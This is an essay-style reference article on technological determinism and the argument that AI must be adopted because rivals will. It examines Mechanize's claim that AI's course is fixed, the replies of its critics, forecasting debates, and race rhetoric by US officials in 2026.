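# Technological determinism and the argument for adopting AI because rivals will

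## Technological determinism and the argument for going with the flow

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. Sociologists and historians of technology mostly use the term to criticise other people's views. The view is common outside universities, and people now often apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Verdegem, in *AI for Everyone?* (2021), wrote that governments and businesses already assumed AI was inevitable.

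A minister or chief executive who talks this way is usually making more than one claim. The inevitability claim is that a given technology will arrive, in roughly a given form, whatever anyone decides. The adaptation argument, or "going with the flow", is that because the technology is coming regardless, policy should adjust to it rather than try to stop, slow or redirect it. The race argument is that one must develop or adopt AI quickly because a rival will do so anyway, and holding back would only give the rival the advantage.

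### A claim about technology and a claim about society

Technological determinism combines two claims, and a person can believe either without the other. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) distinguish them in *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of their collection on the social shaping of technology. The first, a theory of technology, is that machines change because science advances or because each machine leads to the next. The second is a theory of society, in which those changes then remake how people live.

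Their example of the claim about technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a leading microchip doubles in a fixed period. Pundits treat it almost as a law of nature, though by 1999 the period had already lengthened from a year to 18 months. For the claim about society, they use a story from the historian Lynn White, who traced feudalism to the stirrup. A rider without stirrups who lunged too hard with a spear fell off. Stirrups let horse and rider charge as a unit, but this way of fighting needed armour, warhorses and long training, which only a society organised around an elite of landed warriors could support.

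MacKenzie and Wajcman read White's story as a parable more than as history. The stirrup may have brought feudalism to the Franks, but it did not do so in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Conditions among the Franks mattered too, because trade had declined, leaving land as the only reliable wealth, and rulers could seize land and give it to knights. MacKenzie and Wajcman therefore accept the claim about society in a weak form, in which technology matters a great deal alongside much else. They reject the claim about technology, and they think believing it does political damage because the claim about society is partly right. If technology changes how people live together, and people also believe that nobody steers it, they stop treating a large part of their common life as a political matter and discuss only how to adapt.

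Public figures combine the two halves of determinism in different ways. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses an October 2025 video lecture in which US senator Bernie Sanders spoke of AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. Zachary calls this determinism, which seems about half fair. Sanders did talk as if AI's arrival were settled, but he treated its consequences as open. He said that people could avoid the worst of them, and he proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. Determinism can also be pessimistic. According to the essay *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, predicting that social media will destroy democracy is just as deterministic as predicting that it will connect the world.

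### From Veblen to the Chicago World's Fair

The word "technology", meaning all the practical arts together, caught on in America only around 1900, and the economist Thorstein Veblen helped spread it. According to Chandler, in *Technological or Media Determinism*, Veblen also "apparently coined" the term "technological determinism". The idea appears in *The Theory of Business Enterprise*, where Veblen (1904) argued that working with machines wears away inherited institutions of every age, including the law and order on which business itself depends. He thought "the intrusion of a new technology" set his own time apart from early modern Europe. The word "intrusion" implies that technology comes from outside society, and determinists have tended to treat it that way ever since.

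The sociologist William Ogburn gave technological determinism its most durable form in the 1920s. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he held that in modern times inventions usually come first and institutions adjust later, after a delay he called "cultural lag". In one of his examples, American forestry, he estimated that the country went on felling trees as if they would never run out for at least 25 years after it should have begun to conserve them. His main test case was industrial injury. Factory machines hurt huge numbers of workers, yet Americans still had to sue their employers for compensation long after Germany set up a compensation scheme in 1884.

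On this view, institutions always have to catch up with technology. Ogburn's test case is less one-sided than his theory, though. Once American states made employers pay for accidents, he observed, managers had a reason to prevent them, so the law changed how factories ran their machines. Critics also found the notion of lag subjective. Anyone who calls a law late must first decide which law the machines require. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes the idea's long life to this subjectivity, which let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something.

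A blunter version was the unofficial motto of Chicago's Century of Progress Exposition, the world's fair of 1933 and 1934: "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". The fair drew nearly 40 million visitors. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Century of Progress Exposition* traces the motto to the fair's Hall of Science. Scientists had asked for the hall in return for helping the organisers, through the National Research Council, develop a philosophy of science for the fair. Some of the fair's early backers hoped to rebuild public trust in science after the chemical weapons of the First World War. The slogan appeared in the official guidebook, according to *World's Fairs 1933-1939*. The Chicago Public Library's *Century of Progress Records* gives its last words as "Man Adapts", which is closer to how people now talk about AI.

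Not everyone at the fair conformed. Ganz's *The 1933 Chicago World's Fair* describes African Americans, working women and others who pressed their own ideas of progress on the organisers. When a bill to let the fair reopen in 1934 came before the state legislature, a handful of African American legislators, with help from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, delayed it until the management accepted wording that forbade racial discrimination.

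### Bimber's three meanings

People mean different things by technological determinism, so two people can argue about it even when their views are compatible. The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted these meanings into lawlike, norm-based and unintended-consequences accounts.

On the lawlike account, which Bimber calls "nomological", a given technology produces a given kind of society by causal law, whatever people want. The standard illustration is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you feudal society and the steam-mill industrial capitalism. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner took that remark as a working assumption and asked whether technology has its own laws of motion.

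On the norm-based account, technology controls a society because its members have replaced political and ethical judgement with concern for efficiency and productivity. A hospital fits this description if its managers ask only how many more patients each doctor can see with a new system, and not what patients or doctors lose by using it.

The unintended-consequences account is the mildest. It is only the claim that technologies have effects nobody chose or foresaw. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, hoped in 1999 that it would bring people more understanding and harmony. Zachary contrasts that hope with the scams, fabrications and political surveillance that came with the web.

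Bimber thought that only the lawlike account should be called technological determinism. According to a review of *Does Technology Drive History?*, the 1994 collection that contains his essay, he used Marx as a test case, concluded that any theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible, and urged scholars to stop using the term. His distinctions are still useful for judging the advice to adapt. A law of history would leave people nothing to decide. Norm-based determinism lasts only as long as people put efficiency first, and they could stop. If builders cannot foresee what their inventions will do, that looks more like a reason for caution than a reason to think the inventions unstoppable.

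### The adaptation argument in steps

Here is the argument with its premises separated:

1. Someone will build the technology.
2. Its form and uses will be much the same whoever builds it.
3. If one actor holds back, nothing changes.
4. Holding back is costly to the actor who does it.
5. So that actor should adapt.

Premise 3 depends on replaceability, meaning that if one actor abstains, another will do what the first would have done, at about the same time and with about the same result. The most careful versions of premises 3 and 4 come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

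Someone who calls AI inevitable may mean any of the first four lines. The common mistake, often an innocent one, is to defend the first and then treat the other three as if they had also been established. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, at least argues for the first two together.

Ogburn and his collaborator Dorothy Thomas made a classic case for premise 1 in 1922. They argued that once an invention's component parts exist, the invention has to follow, as the steamboat had to follow the boat and the steam engine. Their main evidence was that many inventions had more than one independent inventor. This also lends some support to premise 3, since a second inventor is available if the first gives up. It supports premise 2 much less because, as MacKenzie and Wajcman reply, supposedly identical inventions often turn out to be importantly different.

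The household refrigerator is a simple example of an invention that could have taken another form. In MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that refrigerators run on electric motors rather than natural gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers' choices decades ago. He summarized a long history in one sentence, and cost and engineering may have mattered more than he allowed. Still, it seems safe to say that refrigerators were inevitable, but not that electric ones were.

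Premise 3 can also fail while premise 1 holds. Suppose a technology is sure to appear eventually, only two companies can afford to build it, and one of them stops. The other might take three years longer, or test its product more thoroughly because it is less rushed. Replaceability requires the technology to appear at about the same time anyway, which is a much stronger prediction than that it will appear eventually. A few years' delay can matter a good deal if the historian Thomas Hughes was right that large technical systems are easier to change while they are young, an idea he called technological momentum.

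How much a competitor loses by holding back depends on what its rival is doing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and the American project that followed aimed to build them before Germany did. Germany never mounted a sustained effort, as Zachary notes, though nobody in Washington could have been sure of that in 1939. Even if an atomic bomb was inevitable, a slower American project would not have given Germany the lead that the project's founders feared.

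Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because premises 3 and 4 concern one actor holding back alone. Rivals who could hold back together might each do better than if they all pressed on. The advice to adapt therefore needs the further assumption that rivals cannot hold back together, which people who give the advice often leave unstated.

Winner warned that if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, it probably will become so. Some people also have reasons to sound more certain than they are. According to *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, venture capitalists and the National Science Foundation, which funds research in the United States, both want to hear deterministic predictions in a sales pitch. A founder's or grant applicant's claim that a technology is inevitable is therefore weak evidence that it is.

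### Developing AI and adopting it

Different kinds of actors make this argument. A state may be racing to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because it fears that a rival state will gain a military or economic lead. A company may be racing to develop the same models because it fears losing customers, staff and investors to a competitor. Hospitals, schools, law firms and government offices do not develop AI, but they feel pressure to adopt it because similar institutions are doing so.

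Premise 3 means something different for an adopter than for a developer. If a company decides not to build a model, the worry is that a competitor will release much the same model anyway. If a hospital decides against AI software for transcribing consultations, other hospitals still buy it, but nobody else records this hospital's patients, so its refusal determines whether they are recorded. An adopter who wants to go with the flow must therefore rely almost entirely on premise 4, the disadvantages of waiting. Premise 2 also matters, because if the product's form is still open, the hospital can negotiate who keeps the recordings before it signs anything.

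Evidence about one kind of actor is therefore poor evidence about another. Proof that the leading developers are racing would not show that a school loses anything by waiting a year, and proof that schools do well by waiting would not show that a state could safely stop developing frontier models. Some actors have both roles, such as a government that funds the development of models and also buys chatbots for its tax office, and they need to consider the question separately for each role.

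The history of societies that refused a technology bears on premises 1 and 3, and research into who sets a technology's direction bears on premise 2. Evidence about whether the rival is racing and what late adopters lose bears on premise 4. Attempts by competitors to slow down together help test whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

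## The case that the course of AI is already fixed

The most uncompromising recent statement of the inevitability claim is *The future of AI is already written*, by the founders of the start-up Mechanize (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They begin by rejecting as false a choice their company seems to face, between building AI agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do the jobs they already have. They argue that agents will be so much more useful than tools that somebody will certainly build them, and that Mechanize can only decide whether to speed this up or leave it to others.

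Barnett and colleagues argue that, whatever anyone now chooses, people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and will develop them in much the same way. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Someone can put a barrier in the way, but the water reaches the valley floor in the end. They reject the popular image of humanity as a ship's captain, free to pick a destination and steer round storms. Their claim covers what people build, in what order and in what form, and the evidence is much better for some parts of it than for others.

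### Mechanize's argument step by step

The argument starts from physical limits. Nobody could invent the telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies the "tech tree", a term from strategy games for a chart showing which inventions unlock others. They hold that people discover the tree rather than design it.

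One reason Barnett and colleagues give is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. The other reason is that societies with no contact arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare the eyes of vertebrates with those of octopuses and their relatives. The two evolved separately, but both have a cornea, lens, iris and retina.

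Barnett and colleagues then argue that economic incentives explain why somebody always takes up what physics allows, though they admit exceptions. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and several countries built them. Human cloning looks to them like a real counterexample, but a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, so they think its absence so far is weak evidence against their argument. They conclude with a narrower rule, that governments may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but cannot forgo it.

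AI is supposed to be that kind of technology because a machine can in principle perform any task. Barnett and colleagues give the example of cleaning. If cleaners use vacuums, every room still needs a person in it, but if a humanoid robot can clean on its own, a factory can make a thousand of them for a thousand rooms. They think the same is true of virtually every job, so agents that replace people will supplant tools that assist them. They also think this should happen soon, because it would bring abundance, medical cures and much longer lives. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job.

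The advice to help depends on that last claim about the benefits, because inevitability alone is not a reason to hurry something, and few people treat the certainty of death as one. Yet the essay gives this claim the least support of any, as a self-described technodeterminist complained in a reply called *Water Above the Ocean*. *Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI models to serve individual users, raises a more awkward problem by quoting Barnett's own guess, from earlier in 2025, that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people will live on redistribution, investments and charity. Perhaps they will, but the tech tree does not settle that, because it depends on politics.

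### Older evidence for a fixed sequence

Heilbroner defended a similar view of production technology in 1967, with more reservations. He believed that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and nuclear power had to follow electricity, because the technical conquest of nature follows only one main path. He cited simultaneous discovery as part of his evidence. He also thought that technology makes no sudden leaps, since nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. And he suggested that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would be strange if inventions arrived at random.

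He attributed this pattern to two constraints. To build a machine, people need the knowledge of how to build it and what he called the material competence of their age. Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. An engine that does useful work needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. For a working engine to become an industrial technology, many other industries must be able to change their products to suit it, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

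This argument is stronger than a list of coincidences because it explains why the sequence should hold. It also applies to AI. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But a prerequisite sets only the earliest date at which an invention can appear. The two-year gap shows how fast a well-funded company moved when it was already trying to build such a model, but not how long the gap would have been if nobody had been trying.

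Heilbroner believed that invention follows one main path, but he drew a weaker conclusion than Mechanize does. He thought that rewards and public policy help decide where technology advances. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions to hinder them. He also thought that a machine's design reflects the wages and education of its operators. He treated technological determinism as the problem of a particular period, in which technical change had been unleashed while the means of controlling it were still rudimentary, and he expected the problem to last until the public had far more control.

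In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) rested their case largely on what is now the best-known catalogue of simultaneous inventions, a list of 148 that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. They also concluded that nobody can know an inevitable invention in advance, which is hard to reconcile with how people now use their work. In hindsight, one can say that the electric railway followed from the railway and the electric motor, but nobody can use the list to work out which of the things now imaginable will follow from the large language model.

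The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, suggested in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Knowledge is hard to take back once people have it. Attention is easier to shift, because funders, employers and laws can redirect it. Merton names emerging social needs as one of the things that focus it.

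Kevin Kelly, the technology writer and founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the popular version of this case in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). In a related essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, he offers three kinds of evidence. Measured trends of technical progress continue despite attempts to change them, ancient societies on different continents invented similar things in a similar order, and most inventions had more than one inventor. Kelly admits that only rerunning history could prove the point, but he has better data on duplication than most. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American academic scientists in 1974, 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said at least three times. In a study of patent disputes over who came first, both sides could prove they had a working model within a year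 of each other in 70 per cent of cases. The patent figure is less impressive than it looks. Such disputes arise only when two people have invented the same thing, so the figure measures how close in time rivals usually are, not how often inventors have rivals.

### What simultaneous discovery leaves open

All this is good evidence against the idea that inventions depend on a lone genius. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray's filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, and the world would still have had telephones without Bell. In a crowded field, then, one inventor can usually replace another, but that is far from enough to show that a technology's course is inevitable.

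Kelly cites a statistical test by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The counts fell as the number of discoverers rose, matching a Poisson distribution, which describes events that have a small chance of happening in each of many places, such as mutations along a chromosome. Kelly concludes that who discovered what was essentially chance, so individual discoverers are replaceable.

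The same distribution also implies that some discoveries within reach go unmade. If each has μ independent discoverers on average, the share with exactly k discoverers is μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!, where e is about 2.718, so the share with none is e^(−μ). With an average of one discoverer, about 37 per cent of reachable discoveries go unmade during the period in question. With an average of three, about 5 per cent do. Unmade discoveries cannot appear in a list of multiple discoveries, so the pattern that Kelly cites as evidence of inevitability also fits a world in which people miss a fair number of the things they could have found.

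Kelly replies that most duplicates leave no record, because scientists often drop a line of work when they hear that others are pursuing it. If so, the true average is higher than the lists suggest and the missed share is smaller. The average is presumably high in AI research, because so many well-funded groups work on similar problems, so the determinist has a stronger case there than in the history of invention as a whole. A determinist can also argue, perhaps correctly, that someone will find the missed discoveries later, but this gives up the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place.

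Inventions do not always appear soon after they become technically possible. Wheelbarrows and spectacles appeared only in the Middle Ages, and anaesthesia and barbed wire only in the mid-nineteenth century, though earlier societies had the technical means to make them. The economic historian Mokyr argued in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001) that the ideas had not occurred to anyone. People adopted these inventions enthusiastically once they saw them, so a lack of demand does not explain the delay.

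Mokyr thinks that people who list duplicate inventions are answering the wrong question. Hall and Héroult could replace each other because they drew on the same chemistry, but it is harder to say whether anyone would have had that chemistry. Mokyr asks whether other cultures would eventually have made a light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He finds room for accident at three points. People may never acquire the relevant knowledge of nature, they may never turn that knowledge into a working technique, or they may have the technique and choose another. Nobody can rerun history to test his answer about the light bulb, and he concedes that such speculation cannot be very specific about the alternatives.

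For AI, a determinist has a strong answer about knowledge. Any accidents that led to the computer and the neural network have already happened, and researchers in many countries share the resulting knowledge, so it hardly matters now whether another civilisation would have discovered the same things. That leaves Mokyr's other two openings, what people make of the knowledge and which of the resulting techniques they use.

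Some of the best evidence against Mechanize on design comes from Kelly himself. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable in the abstract, and he cites a count of 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. But he does not think the particular form of an invention is inevitable, and his examples include Edison's carbonised bamboo filament and the specific designs of the microphone, the laser and the transistor.

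His most telling case is from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and three places in the United States, independently derived the same formula for working out when a chain reaction will sustain itself, though they wrote it differently and made different assumptions. Two of the teams used the formula in their experimental work, and one of those went on to make the bomb, while the other four treated it as theory.

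The transistor had a similar history. Two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did. France chose to spend its science money on nuclear power rather than on modernising its telephones. Westinghouse saw no home market and closed the laboratory. The United States invested heavily in semiconductors.

A determinist can fairly reply that the world got the bomb and the transistor anyway, but who had them and what for mattered a great deal to the countries concerned. Anyone who replies this way also retreats from Mechanize's position, because the choice that Barnett and colleagues want to rule out, between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them, is a choice about design and use. The older literature also doesn't support the idea that a problem has only one efficient solution. Heilbroner, arguing for an orderly sequence,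 quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying. Most of those presumably lost out, as a determinist would expect, but both the aeroplane and the helicopter survived.

### The wheel in Mexico

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish avoids one weakness of the Hall and Héroult case, because the two societies had no background knowledge in common. But Drago criticises this comparison most strongly. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed independently. Drago points out that the peoples of Mexico and Central America knew the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Even the Maya, who built raised and paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, carried loads along them on foot.

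The usual explanation is that the region had no animals fit to pull a cart. Drago rejects this because people can push carts and barrows themselves. The determinist's best answer is that local conditions differed, and that a porter may do better than a handcart on steep or broken ground. Barnett and colleagues allow for local constraints, and the matter is hard to settle so long afterwards. But on either account, people in the region had the idea and did not put it to use. If local conditions explain that, the efficient solution varies from place to place, and a society that changes its conditions may change which technology prevails.

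The comparison with eyes has a similar weakness. Octopuses and people evolved much the same kind of eye, but spiders have eight eyes, as Drago says, and insects do well with compound eyes, which work differently.

A determinist can also argue that the better technology wins eventually, and that accident decides only how long it takes. *Human agency at stake*, by a writer posting as senyakk, gives the example of Cornelius Drebbel's navigable submarine of 1620. It aroused little enthusiasm, and almost two centuries passed before anyone used such vessels in combat, because the supporting science and industry did not exist. The determinist may well be right about the long run, but that would have done little to help an admiral in 1621 decide whether to build submarines.

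Drago objects that nothing could count against this style of argument. If a society lacks a technology, one can always say that it has not waited long enough. He makes the same objection to Mechanize's narrower rule, since anyone can say that a technology people gave up must not have had an overwhelming advantage. He is right if people judge the advantage only after seeing what happened, but they can judge it beforehand. Barnett and colleagues treat cloning as a weak test because children take a long time to grow up, a reason that does not depend on whether people adopted cloning. The rule would be false if capable rivals had all known that a technology would bring them a quick and decisive advantage and had still given it up for generations. Whether this has ever happened is a separate question.

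### A fixed destination and an open route

Even if Mechanize is right that machines will one day do nearly all work, how soon that happens could still depend on what people do. Barnett and colleagues grant that barriers delay automation, and they urge readers to help accelerate it. Their job advertisement makes sense only if hiring more engineers brings automation forward, which it would not do if other companies would have done the same work at the same time. So Mechanize cannot consistently hold that others would have done its work just as soon.

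Drago is harsher, and compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it on, and to John Calvin, who preached to people whose fate he thought God had already decided. His essay takes its title from this comparison. The comparison is a little unfair, because it isn't odd to think an event is certain and want it sooner. But anyone who thinks this way is treating the timing as a choice, and so has to show that sooner is better.

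The order in which technologies are developed may also be open. Drago accepts that nobody could have invented the internet before the industrial revolution, but he sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them when both are within reach. People in AI policy use the term "differential technological development" for deliberately speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power while they were still too expensive to compete, costs fell as production grew, and they now compete with fossil fuels.

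The obvious answer from Barnett and colleagues is that energy always had substitutes and AI does not. This is probably their most important disagreement with Drago. But the renewables case suggests that substitutes are partly something people create. When only coal and oil could power an economy cheaply, a determinist could have said, correctly at the time, that no real alternative existed. The determinist has a better argument in the vacuum cleaner example. A tool that needs a person to operate it can never be more plentiful than people, so once an agent matches the person, the tool falls behind the agent, however much anyone spent developing it.

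Drago hopes that AI which assists people can stay competitive for a long time, through models that are trained on one person's knowledge and act in that person's interest, and through narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He based this partly on the state of the technology in 2025, when agents were unreliable and assistive tools were already useful. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that part of his case. He also acknowledges that he cannot guarantee success. His point about timing still holds. Once ordinary people lose their wages, they can't pay for tools that would keep them in work, so a society that wants such tools has to build them early.

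*Water Above the Ocean* is the most interesting of the replies because it accepts so much of the determinist view. Its writer believes that the way a society produces its goods largely shapes its politics. Rice farming, for instance, needs shared irrigation and so favours larger groups than wheat farming does. This belief makes the writer more worried about AI, because governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour may stop caring how those citizens live. The writer is a fairly strong determinist about technology's effect on society but a much weaker one about the course of technology itself. Someone who believes that technology shapes society this much has more reason to care which technology comes and how.

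The writer then takes Mechanize's image literally. Water runs downhill, yet a great deal of it is in lakes and glaciers, some of it miles above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish still exist. A determinist can reply that the Amish survive inside a country that defends them, and that a whole nation living as they do would have no such protector. That seems right as far as it goes, and it brings competition between states into the argument.

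The writer's other example is harder to answer. Britain was always going to lose its empire, because it was too small and governing from so far away was too expensive. Australia and Canada left slowly and peacefully. In India, millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died when British rule ended. Someone who knew in 1940 that India would become independent could not have told from that alone whether the change would be peaceful or violent, which mattered most to the people living through it. The writer thinks delay does harm too, and expects people to die because of fights to hold back self-driving cars. But anyone who speeds AI up has to weigh those deaths against the risk of leaving society less time to prepare, and cannot claim to be an innocent agent "of gravity".

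In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Kulveit objects that Mechanize assumes humanity will remain as badly coordinated as it is now. Kulveit thinks the trend is towards more deliberate collective action, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose its path through the tech tree. The determinist's answer is that advanced AI will arrive before any such civilisation does. Both claims are forecasts, and a determinist who gives this answer concedes that the course of technology depends on how well people can act together.

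### Forecasts of AI and readings of history

Engineering can only partly account for confidence about where AI will end up. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace that confidence to rival readings of the past. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. "Transformationalists" think AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics" doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. A strong transformationalist thinks the change is certain, and a weak one thinks it likely. Barnett and colleagues are strong transformationalists.

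People have made forecasts of this kind for more than a century. At the start of the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, derived a law of acceleration from it, extended the law to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people could be surer that a technological "Singularity" was coming than of how it would happen. He meant a point beyond which human affairs as we know them cannot continue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the argument furthest. He says that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a new one takes over each time, and the whole series keeps growing exponentially.

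His long-standing opponent, Theodore Modis, uses some of the same data but thinks that progress as a whole follows an S-curve too, and has yet to level off. They disagree about which curve fits history, and an exponential and an S-curve look much alike early on. Neither school's forecasts inspire much confidence. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

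Weaker forms of the claim may still depend on the strong one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's laws. The surveys suggested that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and that about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People who attend such events are more likely than most to take AGI seriously. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts' estimates already reflected ideas like Vinge's and Kurzweil's, in which case the survey was not independent evidence for those ideas.

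Fisher and Severini argue that a transformationalist has to defend three beliefs that no experiment can settle: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that long-run patterns in history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who gave each belief a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, should be about 73 per cent confident in all three. That is a good reason to plan for AGI, but it falls well short of certainty that AGI will arrive. Fisher and Severini challenge the belief in exponential growth by citing economists who found that research productivity has been halving roughly every 13 years, so that each new idea takes more research effort than the last.

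Barnett and colleagues could answer that their argument does not need exponential progress. It also works on a slower timetable, as long as no large class of tasks stays permanently beyond machines. AI has also advanced quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote, and some of the sceptical points they report now look weaker, such as the worry that models trained on human behaviour cannot do better than humans. The determinist's case about what AI will be able to do has become stronger. But a forecast that AI will be capable of nearly every job does not establish whether people will give it every job, or on what terms.

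Fisher and Severini add that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Vinge had already argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, since they had so much to gain. A determinist will reply that competitors believe AGI is inevitable because the gains are real. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on what rivals will do to one another, no longer on the order in which inventions become possible.

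## The case that rivals leave no choice

Competition between societies can make a technology's course look fixed even when nothing in the technology itself fixes it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed this in 2015 as a foundation for technological determinism, calling it "military-economic adaptationism". Societies choose their machines, and the laws and institutions that go with them, for many reasons, and some of those choices make a society richer or better armed. A society that chooses otherwise may lose a war or its trade, or it may foresee that loss and copy its neighbours. Eventually most of the surviving societies have made similar choices, and the trend looks like a law of history even though people made a decision at every step.

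Suppose ten neighbouring states could all build railways, and one refuses because its people like their countryside as it is. The other nine can soon move an army to its border in two days. The tenth state can then hold out only until another state invades or its own generals persuade it to build. Its neighbours, rather than the steam engine itself, more or less force it to lay track.

Barnett and colleagues explain why somebody will adopt a powerful technology, and Dafoe's mechanism fills a gap in Mechanize's case by explaining why everybody else then has to follow. Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right under different conditions, especially at different scales of analysis. Someone reading the minutes of a single railway company will find quarrels, bribes and abandoned plans, while someone comparing continents over a century will find railways almost everywhere.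 A minister deciding about AI this year is working on a scale closer to the railway company's, so a pattern that holds over generations may be little help in judging what is necessary over the next five years.

The pressure to adopt a technology also varies. Countries have tended to adopt new technologies faster in periods when power was spread more widely among states. Early adoption also matters less for some technologies than for others. Steam, electricity and the computer greatly changed warfare, but slowly, largely by making whole economies more productive, so states that started late had some time to catch up. If AI follows that pattern, competition will push every large state to adopt it, but a state that waits a year or two will not suffer for it, whereas the same delay could be decisive if AI brings a sudden military advantage.

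Even harsh competition selects only for what makes a society strong, so it does not determine features that don't affect wealth or power, and it may favour arrangements that nobody enjoys living under. Competition eliminates societies that fall behind their neighbours, but if reckless use of a technology harms every society equally, the careful ones gain no advantage from their care. A long history of rivals adopting whatever made them stronger is therefore poor evidence that they can safely do the same with a technology whose accidents cross borders.

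### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

American leaders made the race argument repeatedly in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of frontier AI capabilities. President Donald Trump responded the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

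Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put it more starkly a few days earlier at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away on AI.

All three were talking about the disadvantage of holding back, which is premise 4 of the adaptation argument. If anything, they assumed that the result depends on who builds AI, since otherwise it would hardly matter who won. None of them relied on the idea that AI will turn out much the same whoever builds it. A determinist can reconcile the two ideas by saying that the machine will be the same but different owners will use it differently, as they would a rifle. That is a reasonable reply, but it concedes that who builds AI, and for what, is an important choice. People often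 slide from the argument that it makes no difference whether we build AI to the different argument that everything depends on our building it first.

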